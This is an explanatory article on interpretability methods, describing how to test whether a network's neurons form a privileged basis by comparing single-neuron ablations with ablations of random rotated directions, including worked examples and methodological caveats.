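# Testing for a privileged basis by comparing neuron ablations with random-direction ablations

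## Neurons, directions and what a privileged basis is

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers often study a trained network by asking what makes each neuron, a single entry in that list, respond. In a network that classifies photographs, one neuron may respond to curves and another to dog snouts. This approach assumes that neurons are a better way to divide up the layer than the alternatives. One way to test this assumption is to delete single neurons, then arbitrary mixtures of neurons from the same layer, and compare how much each deletion harms the network's performance.

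A layer with n neurons produces n numbers for each input. These are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional vector space called the activation space. A neuron, which some authors call a "unit", is one coordinate. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across an image, a neuron means one channel, which is the output of one filter at all positions. A direction is any vector of length one in activation space. Neuron i is the direction with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, while most directions mix many neurons. The neuron directions together form the native basis.

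The activations of two neurons can be plotted on a plane, with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. An input that produces activations of 3 and 4 is the point (3, 4), at distance 5 from the origin. If we rotate the axes anticlockwise by 45 degrees and leave the point where it is, its coordinates become (3 + 4)/√2, about 4.95, and (4 − 3)/√2, about 0.71. Its distance from the origin is still 5, and the distances and angles between the points of different inputs don't change either. The first of the new axes is an equal mixture of the two neurons.

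In n dimensions, an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, rotates or reflects the axes, and the activation vector a has coordinates Qa on the new axes. A random rotation is a Q drawn uniformly from all such matrices, and in a wide layer each of its axes mixes nearly all the neurons. Ablating a neuron means fixing its coordinate at a constant, usually zero or its mean, and the same operation works on the coordinate along any other direction.

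### The symmetry of a linear network

Whether the neurons deserve special treatment depends on what the rest of the network does with them. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from the simplest case, a two-layer network without an activation function (the nonlinear function that ordinary networks apply to each neuron). Its output is f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers, and its hidden activations are W₁x. Since QᵀQ is the identity, inserting it between the two matrices changes nothing:

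f(x) = W₂W₁x = (W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)x, for every orthogonal Q.

The right-hand side is also a two-layer linear network, with first-layer weights QW₁ and second-layer weights W₂Qᵀ. Its hidden activations are the original ones rotated by Q. It gives the same output for every input, so its accuracy and loss are also the same. Suppose one hidden neuron responds only to redness and another only to roundness. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons respond to both properties. What a single hidden neuron responds to therefore depends on which of these equivalent networks training happened to reach.

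If training is equally likely to reach any of the equivalent networks, each neuron is a random direction relative to whatever the layer represents. Ablating a neuron then does the same damage, averaged over many networks, as ablating a random direction. A consistent gap between the two is a sign that something has broken the symmetry.

The algebra would work with any invertible matrix and its inverse, but rotations make a fairer comparison because they preserve lengths. The argument concerns only what a network can compute, not how training finds the weights. Training may be far more likely to find one network than another that computes the same function.

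An activation function that acts on each neuron separately ends the equivalence, because rotating a vector and then applying the function gives a different result from doing the two in the reverse order. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the first layer's values by a random orthogonal matrix before the activation function, froze that layer, and retrained the later ones. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn. The later layers could have undone every rotation if the network had been linear, but here they could not, and error rose much as it did in a network whose frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

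### Privileged bases and superposition

The usual term for axes of this kind, a privileged basis, comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A basis is privileged when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes its directions special and so makes features more likely to align with them. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve, though the paper offers three working definitions and commits to none. In the paper's account, each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The representation is basis-aligned if every feature's direction corresponds to a single neuron, and partially aligned if every direction involves only a few neurons.

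A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether features align with it, but they caution that it doesn't guarantee alignment and report that features often don't align. For this reason, they mostly reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, though many other researchers use it for any coordinate of a layer.

The privileged axes do not have to be the neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats the native basis as one example of a set of directions that some function in the network singles out. Its experiments used new activation functions that single out other directions, and after training the activations clustered around those directions. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), which studied autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input), concludes that alignment with the axes results from such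 design choices and is not an inherent property of deep learning.

Superposition is one reason features may not align with neurons. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. The features then interfere with one another, but the interference stays low as long as few of them are active at once. With more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several unrelated features. These neurons are called polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic.

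The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. A layer might have polysemantic neurons without superposition if it represents fewer features than it has neurons, in perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, a natural way to multiply two numbers x and y is to compute (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and a network that does this has neurons that respond to both numbers, although the problem has only two dimensions. When features are perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons, some rotation gives each feature its own axis, and the rotated axes are easier to interpret than the neurons, but under superposition no rotation can do this for all the features.

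### Four separate claims

Researchers say that neurons are "special" or "privileged" in several senses, and evidence for one sense often passes for evidence for another. Four claims need separate tests:

- The architectural claim: some operation in the network treats the native axes differently from other axes, so that no adjustment of the weights can compensate for an arbitrary rotation. The equations of the network settle this before any training.
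- The alignment claim: after training, the network's features lie along the native axes more closely than chance would produce. This takes measurements on a trained network.
- The importance claim: removing a neuron harms the network more than removing a random direction from the same layer. This takes ablations.
- The interpretability claim: people can make better sense of what a neuron responds to than of what a random direction responds to. This takes a judge, human or automated.

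The last of these depends on the judge as well as the network. A comment on the forum post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when the system is warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher labels it polysemantic. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar proposal by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalization across related patterns.

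The architectural claim holds for a small network in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but the interpretability claim can fail. The network has to store ten features in five hidden neurons and then reconstruct them. Its hidden layer uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Elhage and colleagues varied how often each feature was active while keeping the architecture, and so the privileged basis, the same. For each case they display, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were active at least about half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were active 5 to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic.

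Each feature in the polysemantic networks still belonged to a small set of neurons rather than lying in an arbitrary direction. When features were rarest, each belonged to exactly one pair of neurons. By the paper's definition this is partial alignment, even though any one neuron viewed alone would show a mixture of features. The ReLU is of little use in this network, which learns to avoid its effects where possible, so the network is weak evidence about larger ones. A second toy network, which needs its ReLU to compute absolute values, showed the same shift from monosemantic to polysemantic neurons as features became rarer.

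### Where the claims come apart in transformers

Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. If r is the stream before the layer, a is the attention output and m is the MLP output, the stream after the layer is r + a + m. Inside the MLP, a matrix maps the stream vector to a hidden vector, which is usually longer. An activation function then acts on each entry of the hidden vector, and a second matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream. The entries of the hidden vector are the MLP neurons. According to the architectural claim, the neurons form a privileged basis, but the coordinates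 of the residual stream generally do not, since no activation function acts on them.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that reproduce a behaviour while all other units are held at their mean. For the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, circuits made of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. They suggest that the activation function explains the gap. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't isolate the activation function's effect, because the neuron and output vectors also differ in width and in their place in the computation. A cleaner test would compare the MLP neurons with rotated axes of the same hidden layer.

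The architecture gives little or no reason for the residual stream's native axes to be special, yet they stand out after training. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why the stream's coordinates should be arbitrary. The blocks read from the stream and write to it through matrices, which can absorb a rotation of the stream just as the linear network's matrices absorb Q. The main exception is the normalization step before each block. But in the paper's 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. Randomly rotating the same activations removed these heavy tails.

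They also trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Both performed essentially as well as the original. A transformer can evidently work without special axes in its residual stream, and the alignment looks like a side effect of training. How much removing one of the extreme coordinates harms the model is a separate question, which falls under the importance claim.

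Besides extreme values, another sign of alignment is recurrence. If features tend to settle on single neurons, two networks trained from different random starting weights should contain many of the same neurons in a different order. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared copies of ResNet20, a small convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and found a closer match between their native axes than between rotated ones. Still, separately trained networks do not all share a single set of neurons. Brown and colleagues paired up the neurons of two such networks as well as possible and found that the correlation stayed well below 1, hardly changing as they widened the networks up to 32 times. At most widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

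de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the same kind of comparison on the residual streams of 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate of another and checked the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. In a separate analysis of models saved at many points in training, the gap was close to zero before training and grew as training went on, which again points to a learned effect.

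They also tested how well the native axes track linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The best single native coordinate tracked these properties somewhat better than the best randomly rotated one, but a rotation they optimized for the purpose did far better than either. De Varda and colleagues point out that an axis can carry more information about a property than a random direction does and still respond to many other things.

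## How neurons and random directions are ablated and compared

Researchers test the importance claim by applying the same deletion formula to neurons and to random directions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran this test on image classifiers. For a layer with n neurons, the steps are:

1. Run the trained network on a set of test inputs. Record the layer's activation vector h for each input and the network's overall loss or accuracy.
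2. Draw a random orthogonal n × n matrix Q. Its rows are n perpendicular directions of length one.
3. Choose a direction u and remove it from h on every input: h′ = h − (u·h)u.
4. Pass h′ to the next layer, run the rest of the network as usual, and record how much the loss rises or the accuracy falls. This is the damage.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the n neurons and each of the n rows of Q.
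6. Sort the n neuron damages from largest to smallest, do the same for the n rotated directions, and compare the two curves.

The number u·h is the coordinate of h along u, so step 3 subtracts the part of h that lies along u and leaves the perpendicular part alone. If u is the neuron direction eᵢ, then u·h is simply hᵢ. The formula sets hᵢ to zero and changes nothing else, which is ordinary neuron ablation. To fix the coordinate at its mean instead, let μ be the layer's average activation vector and use

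h′ = h − (u·(h − μ))u.

With u = eᵢ, this replaces hᵢ with μᵢ.

An equivalent method is to rotate h into the new axes, set one coordinate to zero, and rotate back. Skipping the zeroing step is a simple way to check the code, because the two rotations then cancel and the network's output should be unchanged apart from rounding error.

No rotated direction corresponds to a particular neuron, so the test sorts the neurons and the rotated directions separately by how much damage ablating each one does. It then compares the most damaging neuron ablation with the most damaging direction ablation, the second with the second, and so on.

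In a convolutional layer, where a neuron is a whole channel, the same Q acts on the vector of channel values at every position. Deleting a rotated direction therefore removes the same mixture of channels throughout the image, just as deleting a neuron removes one channel throughout. If Q also mixed positions, the comparison would combine the effect of mixing channels with the effect of mixing positions.

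The same formula is now used on language models. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a direction associated with a behaviour at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write a deleted component back. As a control, the experiment removed a random direction in the same way. On two sets of 50 test items, the behaviour appeared 19 and 23 times with the random direction removed, against 21 and 23 times with nothing removed. Removing the random direction still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. Without the wording counts, a reader could not tell whether the removal had little effect on the behaviour or, because of a coding error, no effect at all.

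### Drawing the random rotations

A random rotation should not favour any direction. The usual way to generate one starts with an n × n matrix A of independent Gaussian random numbers and factors it as A = QR, where Q is orthogonal and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Most numerical software can compute this factorization in one call, but the Q it returns is not uniformly distributed.

Mezzadri, in *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups*, traces the problem to the factorization, which is not unique. Flipping the signs of a column of Q and of the matching row of R leaves the product QR the same. The software's rule for selecting one of these factorizations skews the distribution. Multiplying each column of Q by the sign of the matching diagonal entry of R corrects this, because it makes the whole diagonal of R positive. *Sampling the eigenvalues of random orthogonal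 and unitary matrices* (2020) gives the theorem that, for real matrices, Q is uniformly distributed over all orthogonal matrices when the diagonal of R is positive.

In one dimension, for example, A is a single Gaussian number, and the only orthogonal matrices are 1 and −1. A routine that always returns Q = 1 and R = A gives a valid factorization but never produces −1. With the sign correction, Q is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

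The correction makes no difference when a researcher ablates the columns of Q, because deleting u and deleting −u are the same operation. It can matter if the rows are used instead, since flipping a column's sign changes one entry in every row. The correction takes only one line of code, so there is little reason to leave it out.

*Network Dissection* (2017) used this kind of sampling to rotate the 256 channels of a convolutional layer. It also tested partial rotations, Qᵅ, where α = 0 leaves the neurons in place, α = 1 applies the full rotation, and values in between rotate the axes part of the way. In an ablation test, partial rotations could show whether damage changes gradually as the axes move away from the neurons. This only works if Q has no reflection, because the axes can't be rotated gradually into their mirror image.

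The comparison needs more than one random basis, because the n directions in a basis must be perpendicular and so are not independent, and a single basis may happen to contain a direction that the network relies on. With many bases, a researcher can estimate how much the largest damage from ablating a single direction usually varies between bases, and check whether the most damaging neuron falls outside that range. The number of bases limits how strong the evidence can be. If the neurons give a more extreme result than all B random bases, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.09 for 10 bases and 0.01 for 99. More bases do not make up for having only one trained network, because its neurons are still a single sample of what training produces.

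### A four-neuron example

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and its activation vector on some input is h = (4, 0, 0, 0). The rest of the network gives the right answer if the first coordinate exceeds 2.5. The table shows the effect of separately deleting each neuron, and then each axis of a rotated basis in which every axis has ½ as its first entry.

| Deleted direction u | u·h | Remaining activations | Answer |
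|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | wrong |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | right |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | right |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | right |
| ½(1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | (3, −1, −1, −1) | right |
| ½(1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | (3, −1, 1, 1) | right |
| ½(1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | (3, 1, −1, 1) | right |
| ½(1, −1, −1, 1) | 2 | (3, 1, 1, −1) | right |

Of the four neuron deletions, one makes the network fail and three are harmless. In the rotated basis, every deletion leaves 3 in the first coordinate, and the network never fails. The total squared activation removed is the same in both bases: 4² + 0 + 0 + 0 = 16 for the neurons and 2² + 2² + 2² + 2² = 16 for the rotated axes. The rotated basis spreads this total evenly over the four deletions, so no single deletion removes enough to cause a failure.

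The result depends on the threshold, which sets how much signal the network can lose before it fails. If the first coordinate had to exceed 3.5, deleting neurons would still cause one failure, but all four rotated deletions would cause failures, even though the network uses its neurons in the same way. A count of failures can therefore make aligned neurons look either more or less important than rotated directions.

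The contrast in the table also depends on the choice of basis, since few random bases are as even as this one. Deleting a direction whose first entry is u₁ leaves 4(1 − u₁²) in the first coordinate, so with the 2.5 threshold, it causes a failure when u₁² is at least 0.375. In four dimensions, a random direction meets this condition with probability about 0.27, so a random basis causes about 1.1 failures on average, slightly more than the neurons cause. In a layer of 16 neurons with the same threshold and the same single active neuron, the average falls to about 0.14, because a random direction in a wider space usually has a smaller first entry. The contrast is therefore typical of wide layers but not of four-neuron ones.

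### Why average damage can hide a difference

Summarizing the test by comparing the average damage from deleting a neuron with the average damage from deleting a rotated direction can mislead. This follows from a short calculation, not from a reported experiment.

For a given input, let L(h) be the loss as a function of the layer's activations, and let g be its gradient, the vector that gives the rate at which the loss changes with each activation. A small change δ in the activations changes the loss by approximately g·δ. Deleting u makes the change δ = −(u·h)u, so

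damage(u) ≈ −(u·h)(u·g).

Now add the damages over all the axes u₁, …, uₙ of an orthonormal basis, meaning one whose axes are perpendicular and have length one:

total damage ≈ −[(u₁·h)(u₁·g) + … + (uₙ·h)(uₙ·g)] = −g·h.

The last step holds because the bracket is the dot product of h and g written in the coordinates of the new basis, and rotation doesn't change dot products. So the total and the average are the same for the neurons as for any rotated basis. For mean ablation, the total is −g·(h − μ), which doesn't depend on the basis either.

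To first order, then, the two sets of ablations can differ only in how the damage is spread out. If the loss in the four-neuron example were the negative of the first coordinate, the four neuron damages would be 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the four rotated damages would be 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both average 1, but the largest neuron damage is four times the largest rotated one. Researchers therefore compare whole sorted curves, and the top of the curve is often more informative than the mean.

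A difference in averages can still come from higher-order terms. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the next term in the damage is ½(u·h)²(uᵀHu). It measures how sharply the loss curves along u, weighted by how much activation the deletion removes. The totals for this term are

- for the neurons: ½(h₁²H₁₁ + … + hₙ²Hₙₙ)
- for a random basis, on average: (|h|² tr H + 2hᵀHh) / (2(n + 2))

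where |h| is the length of h and tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. In a wide layer, the random-basis total is close to what the neurons would give if there were no relation between how active a neuron is and how sharply the loss curves along it, apart from a contribution from curvature along h itself. Neurons do more damage on average when the most active ones are also those along which the loss curves upward most sharply.

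These approximations hold for small changes, but an ablation can be a large one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the same objection to measuring importance with gradients, which describe the network only near its current activations. Accuracy also has no useful gradient, because each prediction is either right or wrong. Neuron and random-direction ablations can therefore differ in their average effect on accuracy, as the two thresholds in the example show, but this difference may depend more on how close the predictions were to failing than on the neurons.

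### What value to put in place of the deleted one

A neural network has no blank value, so an ablation must replace the value it removes with another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. The common alternatives are the mean, a value taken from another input (resample ablation), and a constant chosen to do the least harm (optimal ablation).

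Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation, separate two ways in which replacing a value can hurt performance. In deletion, the network loses information it needed about the input, and only this kind of harm is evidence that the component was important. In what they call spoofing, the new value acts as false information, either by making one input look like another or by combining with the remaining activations into something the network never met in training.

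Their method sets a component to the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss. They prove that no other replacement value chosen without regard to the input, whether fixed or random, can give a lower loss. The average loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it is drawn from, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Any extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

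The extra damage can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which it has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. These components were attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) and whole MLP blocks, so the percentages may not carry over to single neurons. But Li and Janson also count a direction in activation space as a component, and the formula extends easily:

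h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu,

where c is the best constant for that direction. They search for such constants by starting at the mean and adjusting by gradient descent. A full comparison needs a separate c for each neuron and each rotated direction, which makes it much more expensive than using zero or the mean.

The replacement value can bias the comparison between neurons and random directions. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on most inputs has zero as its most common value. The coordinate along a random direction is a sum of many neurons' activations with positive and negative weights, so it tends to vary around its mean, u·μ, which is usually not zero. Setting this coordinate to zero removes its variation and also shifts the activations by a fixed amount on every input. The average squared change to the activations is (u·μ)² plus the variance of u·h under zero ablation, but only the variance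 under mean ablation.

Setting a neuron to its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. For example, a neuron that is usually 0 and occasionally 10 may have a mean of 1 but almost never take that value. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that mean ablation was more damaging in image classifiers in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose setting each ablated neuron to its most common activation value, which they call peak ablation. To find this value, they sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and take the middle of the bin that contains the most activations. They removed randomly chosen neurons from the attention heads of three language models and an image model, in steps of 10%. Intact, the language model Mistral 7B predicts the next token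 correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of its attention-head neurons removed, its accuracy was 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. With resampling, it was 18 to 27%, depending on where the replacement values came from.

No replacement value was best in every test. In the image model, peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ significantly. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, peak ablation did best with half of the neurons removed, but zero ablation did best with 90% removed. A gap between neurons and random directions is more convincing if it appears under several replacement values, each applied by the same rule to neurons and directions.

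*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats an earlier objection that mean ablation can push a model into unfamiliar states, change measured performance unpredictably and remove variation the model depends on. The paper still uses mean ablation, on the grounds that the loss in rigour is modest and that stricter tests were much harder to satisfy.

A more basic criticism is that these methods do not control how much of a signal they remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this amount on a common scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail, and compare a neuron's activations on the two. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint between those values.

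Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, with an average of 5 over the whole dataset. For the true statement, mean ablation gives a dose of +0.5, so half of the contrast with the pair's midpoint of 4 remains. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which moves the activation well past its value on the false statement. For the false statement, zero ablation gives a dose of +2, which doubles the neuron's signal instead of deleting it.

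Ahmad and colleagues applied different doses to one or two key neurons in each of four language models and measured the response of later components. Between −1 and +1, these responses were close to a straight line. The components had been chosen because their weights connected them to words for truth and falsity, so the finding may not extend to random directions. The criticism of the method does, because the same replacement rule can remove different amounts of signal from a neuron and from a random direction. One way to check for this is to delete gradually, using

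h′ = h − k(u·(h − μ))u

with k rising from 0 to 1, and to compare the damage from neurons and random directions when the activations have changed by the same amount.

### Matching the amount of activation removed

The four-neuron example removed a total of 16 units of squared activation from each basis, split very unequally among the neurons and equally among the rotated axes. The difference is milder in real layers, where some neurons are very active and others almost inactive, while a random direction mixes so many neurons that ablating it usually removes close to the average amount. Part of any gap in damage between the two kinds of ablation may therefore come from removing more activation.

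The mismatch can be even greater for directions that researchers select for a purpose. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compared a direction learned from labelled data with 500 random ones in each of five sets of text representations. The learned directions captured 1.63 to 4.82% of the total variance, compared with an average of 0.049 to 0.259% for the random ones. The random directions' low share is expected, because a random direction in n dimensions captures 1/n of the variance on average. Deleting a random direction is therefore a much smaller intervention than deleting the learned one.

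*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control for the size of the removed vector. The experiment removes a chosen set of features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many rarely active features. It builds a control set by adding other features in random order until their combined vector is about as long as the chosen set's. For single neurons, a researcher could pair each one with random directions that have a similar average (u·h)², or measure damage per unit of squared activation removed.

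A few very active neurons may be important because training has concentrated activation on them, which is one way for a layer to align with its native basis. Matching the amount of activation that each ablation removes excludes this part of the effect. The unmatched comparison shows whether ablating a neuron reduces performance more than ablating a random direction, and the matched one shows whether it still does when both remove the same amount. Reporting both shows whether activity alone explains the gap.

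Matching on damage would not work here because damage is the outcome being compared, but it can suit other questions. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether certain backup components respond to the loss of three particular attention heads or to any comparable disruption. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 closest to the original three in damage, effect on the output and depth. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, which is good evidence that the backups respond specifically to the loss of the original three heads.

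### Random neurons, random directions and principal components

A common control in ablation studies is to delete neurons chosen at random. This shows whether a selected neuron matters more than other neurons, but not whether neurons are a special set of axes, because a randomly chosen neuron is still a neuron. The random features in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* have the same limitation, since they come from the same dictionary as the features under test. A random direction, by contrast, is almost perpendicular to every neuron. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, its entries are typically about 0.03, and the largest is only around 0.1.

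The kind of random direction also affects the control. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits methods for steering a language model along a chosen direction, distinguishes isotropic directions, which are drawn uniformly and match the data only in scale, from directions drawn within the eight dimensions where the activations vary most. If a model's activations lie mostly in a small part of the space, an isotropic direction may have little effect because it points mostly outside that part. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore proposes using mixtures of real activations, or random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, as baselines.

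Baselines like these are a stricter test of the neurons, because they follow the data without giving the native axes any special role. But directions drawn independently in this way are generally not perpendicular, so they don't form an orthonormal basis, which both the equal total of squared activation and the first-order result about average damage require. Rows of a random Q are therefore better for comparing whole bases, while directions matched to the covariance are a useful check on single deletions.

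Principal components are a poor stand-in for an arbitrary basis because they are chosen from the data. The first captures as much variance as possible, and each later one captures as much of the remainder as possible while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. No other orthonormal basis divides the variance more unevenly, so deleting the leading components is likely to do a lot of damage whether or not the neurons are special. Deleting neurons may do less damage than deleting the leading components and still do more than deleting random directions. Some researchers use principal components for pruning because they help identify which axes a network can lose with little damage.

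### Before or after the activation function

A researcher can rotate the values and delete a coordinate either before or after the activation function. Both choices are legitimate, but they test different things. Suppose the values entering a ReLU are (4, −1, −2, −1), which the ReLU turns into (4, 0, 0, 0). The coordinate along u = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) is 0 before the ReLU and 2 after it, so deleting it before the ReLU changes nothing, while deleting it afterwards leaves (3, −1, −1, −1).

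For a single ReLU neuron, zeroing the input has the same effect as zeroing the output, because ReLU maps 0 to 0. This isn't true of every activation function. For example, the sigmoid maps 0 to 0.5, so zeroing its input does not zero its output.

A rotation applied after the activation function usually comes just before the next layer's weights, which can be adjusted to compensate for it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested this on an image classifier by retraining the later layers with and without a random rotation of their input. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, which shows that a suitably adjusted next layer can use the rotated representation just as well. When Brown and colleagues instead rotated the values before the activation function, retraining the later layers could not compensate for it. In the ablation test,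 nothing is retrained and the rotation is undone before the next layer, so only the deletion affects the result.

Deleting a random direction after a ReLU can produce negative values, as in (3, −1, −1, −1). A ReLU never outputs negative numbers, so the next layer receives values that did not occur in training. Setting a single neuron to zero can't cause this problem, so deleting random directions may do extra damage for this reason alone. If deleting neurons still does more damage, the problem does not explain the difference. If both do equal damage, the extra damage from random directions may have hidden a difference.

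Replacing the negative values with zero gives (3, 0, 0, 0), but this partly undoes the deletion, because the coordinate along u becomes 1.5 instead of 0. Deleting before the ReLU avoids impossible values but changes which neurons the ReLU switches on. Running the test both before and after the ReLU shows whether the conclusion depends on where the deletion is made.

Activations can also be possible but unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping individual coordinates between real activation vectors will eventually produce combinations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. For example, if the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Combining the first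 coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from the origin.

This exception affects comparisons between bases. Suppose two neurons vary independently between 0 and 5, so that their activations fill a square. Setting either neuron to zero always gives a point in the square, but deleting the 45-degree direction from the point (5, 0) gives (2.5, −2.5), which lies outside it. The closer a layer's neurons are to being independent, the more its activations after a neuron deletion resemble those it normally produces, and the less they do after the deletion of a rotated direction.

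Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless unnatural activations from potentially misleading ones. A change is harmless if the next layer's weights map it to zero, because it then has no effect on what that layer computes. A change can mislead researchers if it switches on parts of the network that would normally be inactive, because the resulting behaviour is little evidence of how the network usually works. Measuring how far an activation is from natural ones is not enough to tell these cases apart.

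### Redundancy, self-repair and sets of directions

Removing an important neuron can leave a network's performance intact because other neurons carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe this as a central limitation of single-neuron ablation in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They add that ablation only shows how losing a neuron affects a network that was trained with it, not whether the network needed to learn that neuron.

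Redundancy can also make deleting a rotated direction more damaging than deleting a neuron, even when each neuron carries a clean copy of the signal. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the next layer can work with either. On an input where h = (3, 3), deleting one neuron leaves (0, 3), so the next layer can still use the signal. Deleting (1, 1)/√2 leaves (0, 0) and removes the signal, while deleting (1, −1)/√2 changes nothing. In a wide layer, a random direction is unlikely to line up with such a pair, so deleting a single neuron or a single random direction may not reveal the pair's importance.

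Later parts of the network can also compensate for an ablation. Gong and colleagues studied three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help it choose the right name in a sentence. Removing all three changed the model's margin in favour of the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Removing the three together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

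The excess is an interaction. For two components u and v, it is

interaction(u, v) = damage(u and v) − damage(u) − damage(v).

Tests that delete one direction at a time cannot detect a backup that is completely dormant in the intact network. Gong and colleagues show mathematically that such a backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on any measure applied to one component at a time before anything has been removed.

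Ahmad and colleagues argue that some components counteract the original signal all along, and that deleting the signal just stops this counteraction. They dispute the usual explanation that backups switch on after an ablation. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed their pattern. Under either explanation, the damage from a single deletion can understate how much the network normally relies on the deleted part.

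Normalization layers create another indirect effect. They rescale activations using statistics such as the variance, so removing one component can change the scale of everything that remains. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports a severe case in sequence-labeling models whose normalization pooled statistics along the sequence. The effect of removing a component from a trained model differed by roughly a factor of ten from the effect of retraining without it, because the ablation also cut a path through the shared statistics. The effect isn't always large, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling. Researchers can check for it by holding the normalization statistics at their values from the intact run.

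Deleting sets of directions addresses redundancy more directly. For k perpendicular directions, the formula becomes

h′ = h − (u₁·h)u₁ − … − (uₖ·h)uₖ.

The researcher plots performance against k, the number of directions removed, once for neurons and once for the rows of each random Q. If the directions are removed in random order, many orders are needed. Morcos and colleagues used 10 for their neuron deletions. If the most damaging directions are removed first, the researcher should rank them on different data from the final measurement, so that chance errors in the ranking do not inflate the result.

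Morcos and colleagues tested random directions by adding noise instead of deleting the directions. They scaled the noise to each neuron's variance, so the noise depends on the native basis, and their noise curves are therefore not directly comparable to their neuron-deletion curves.

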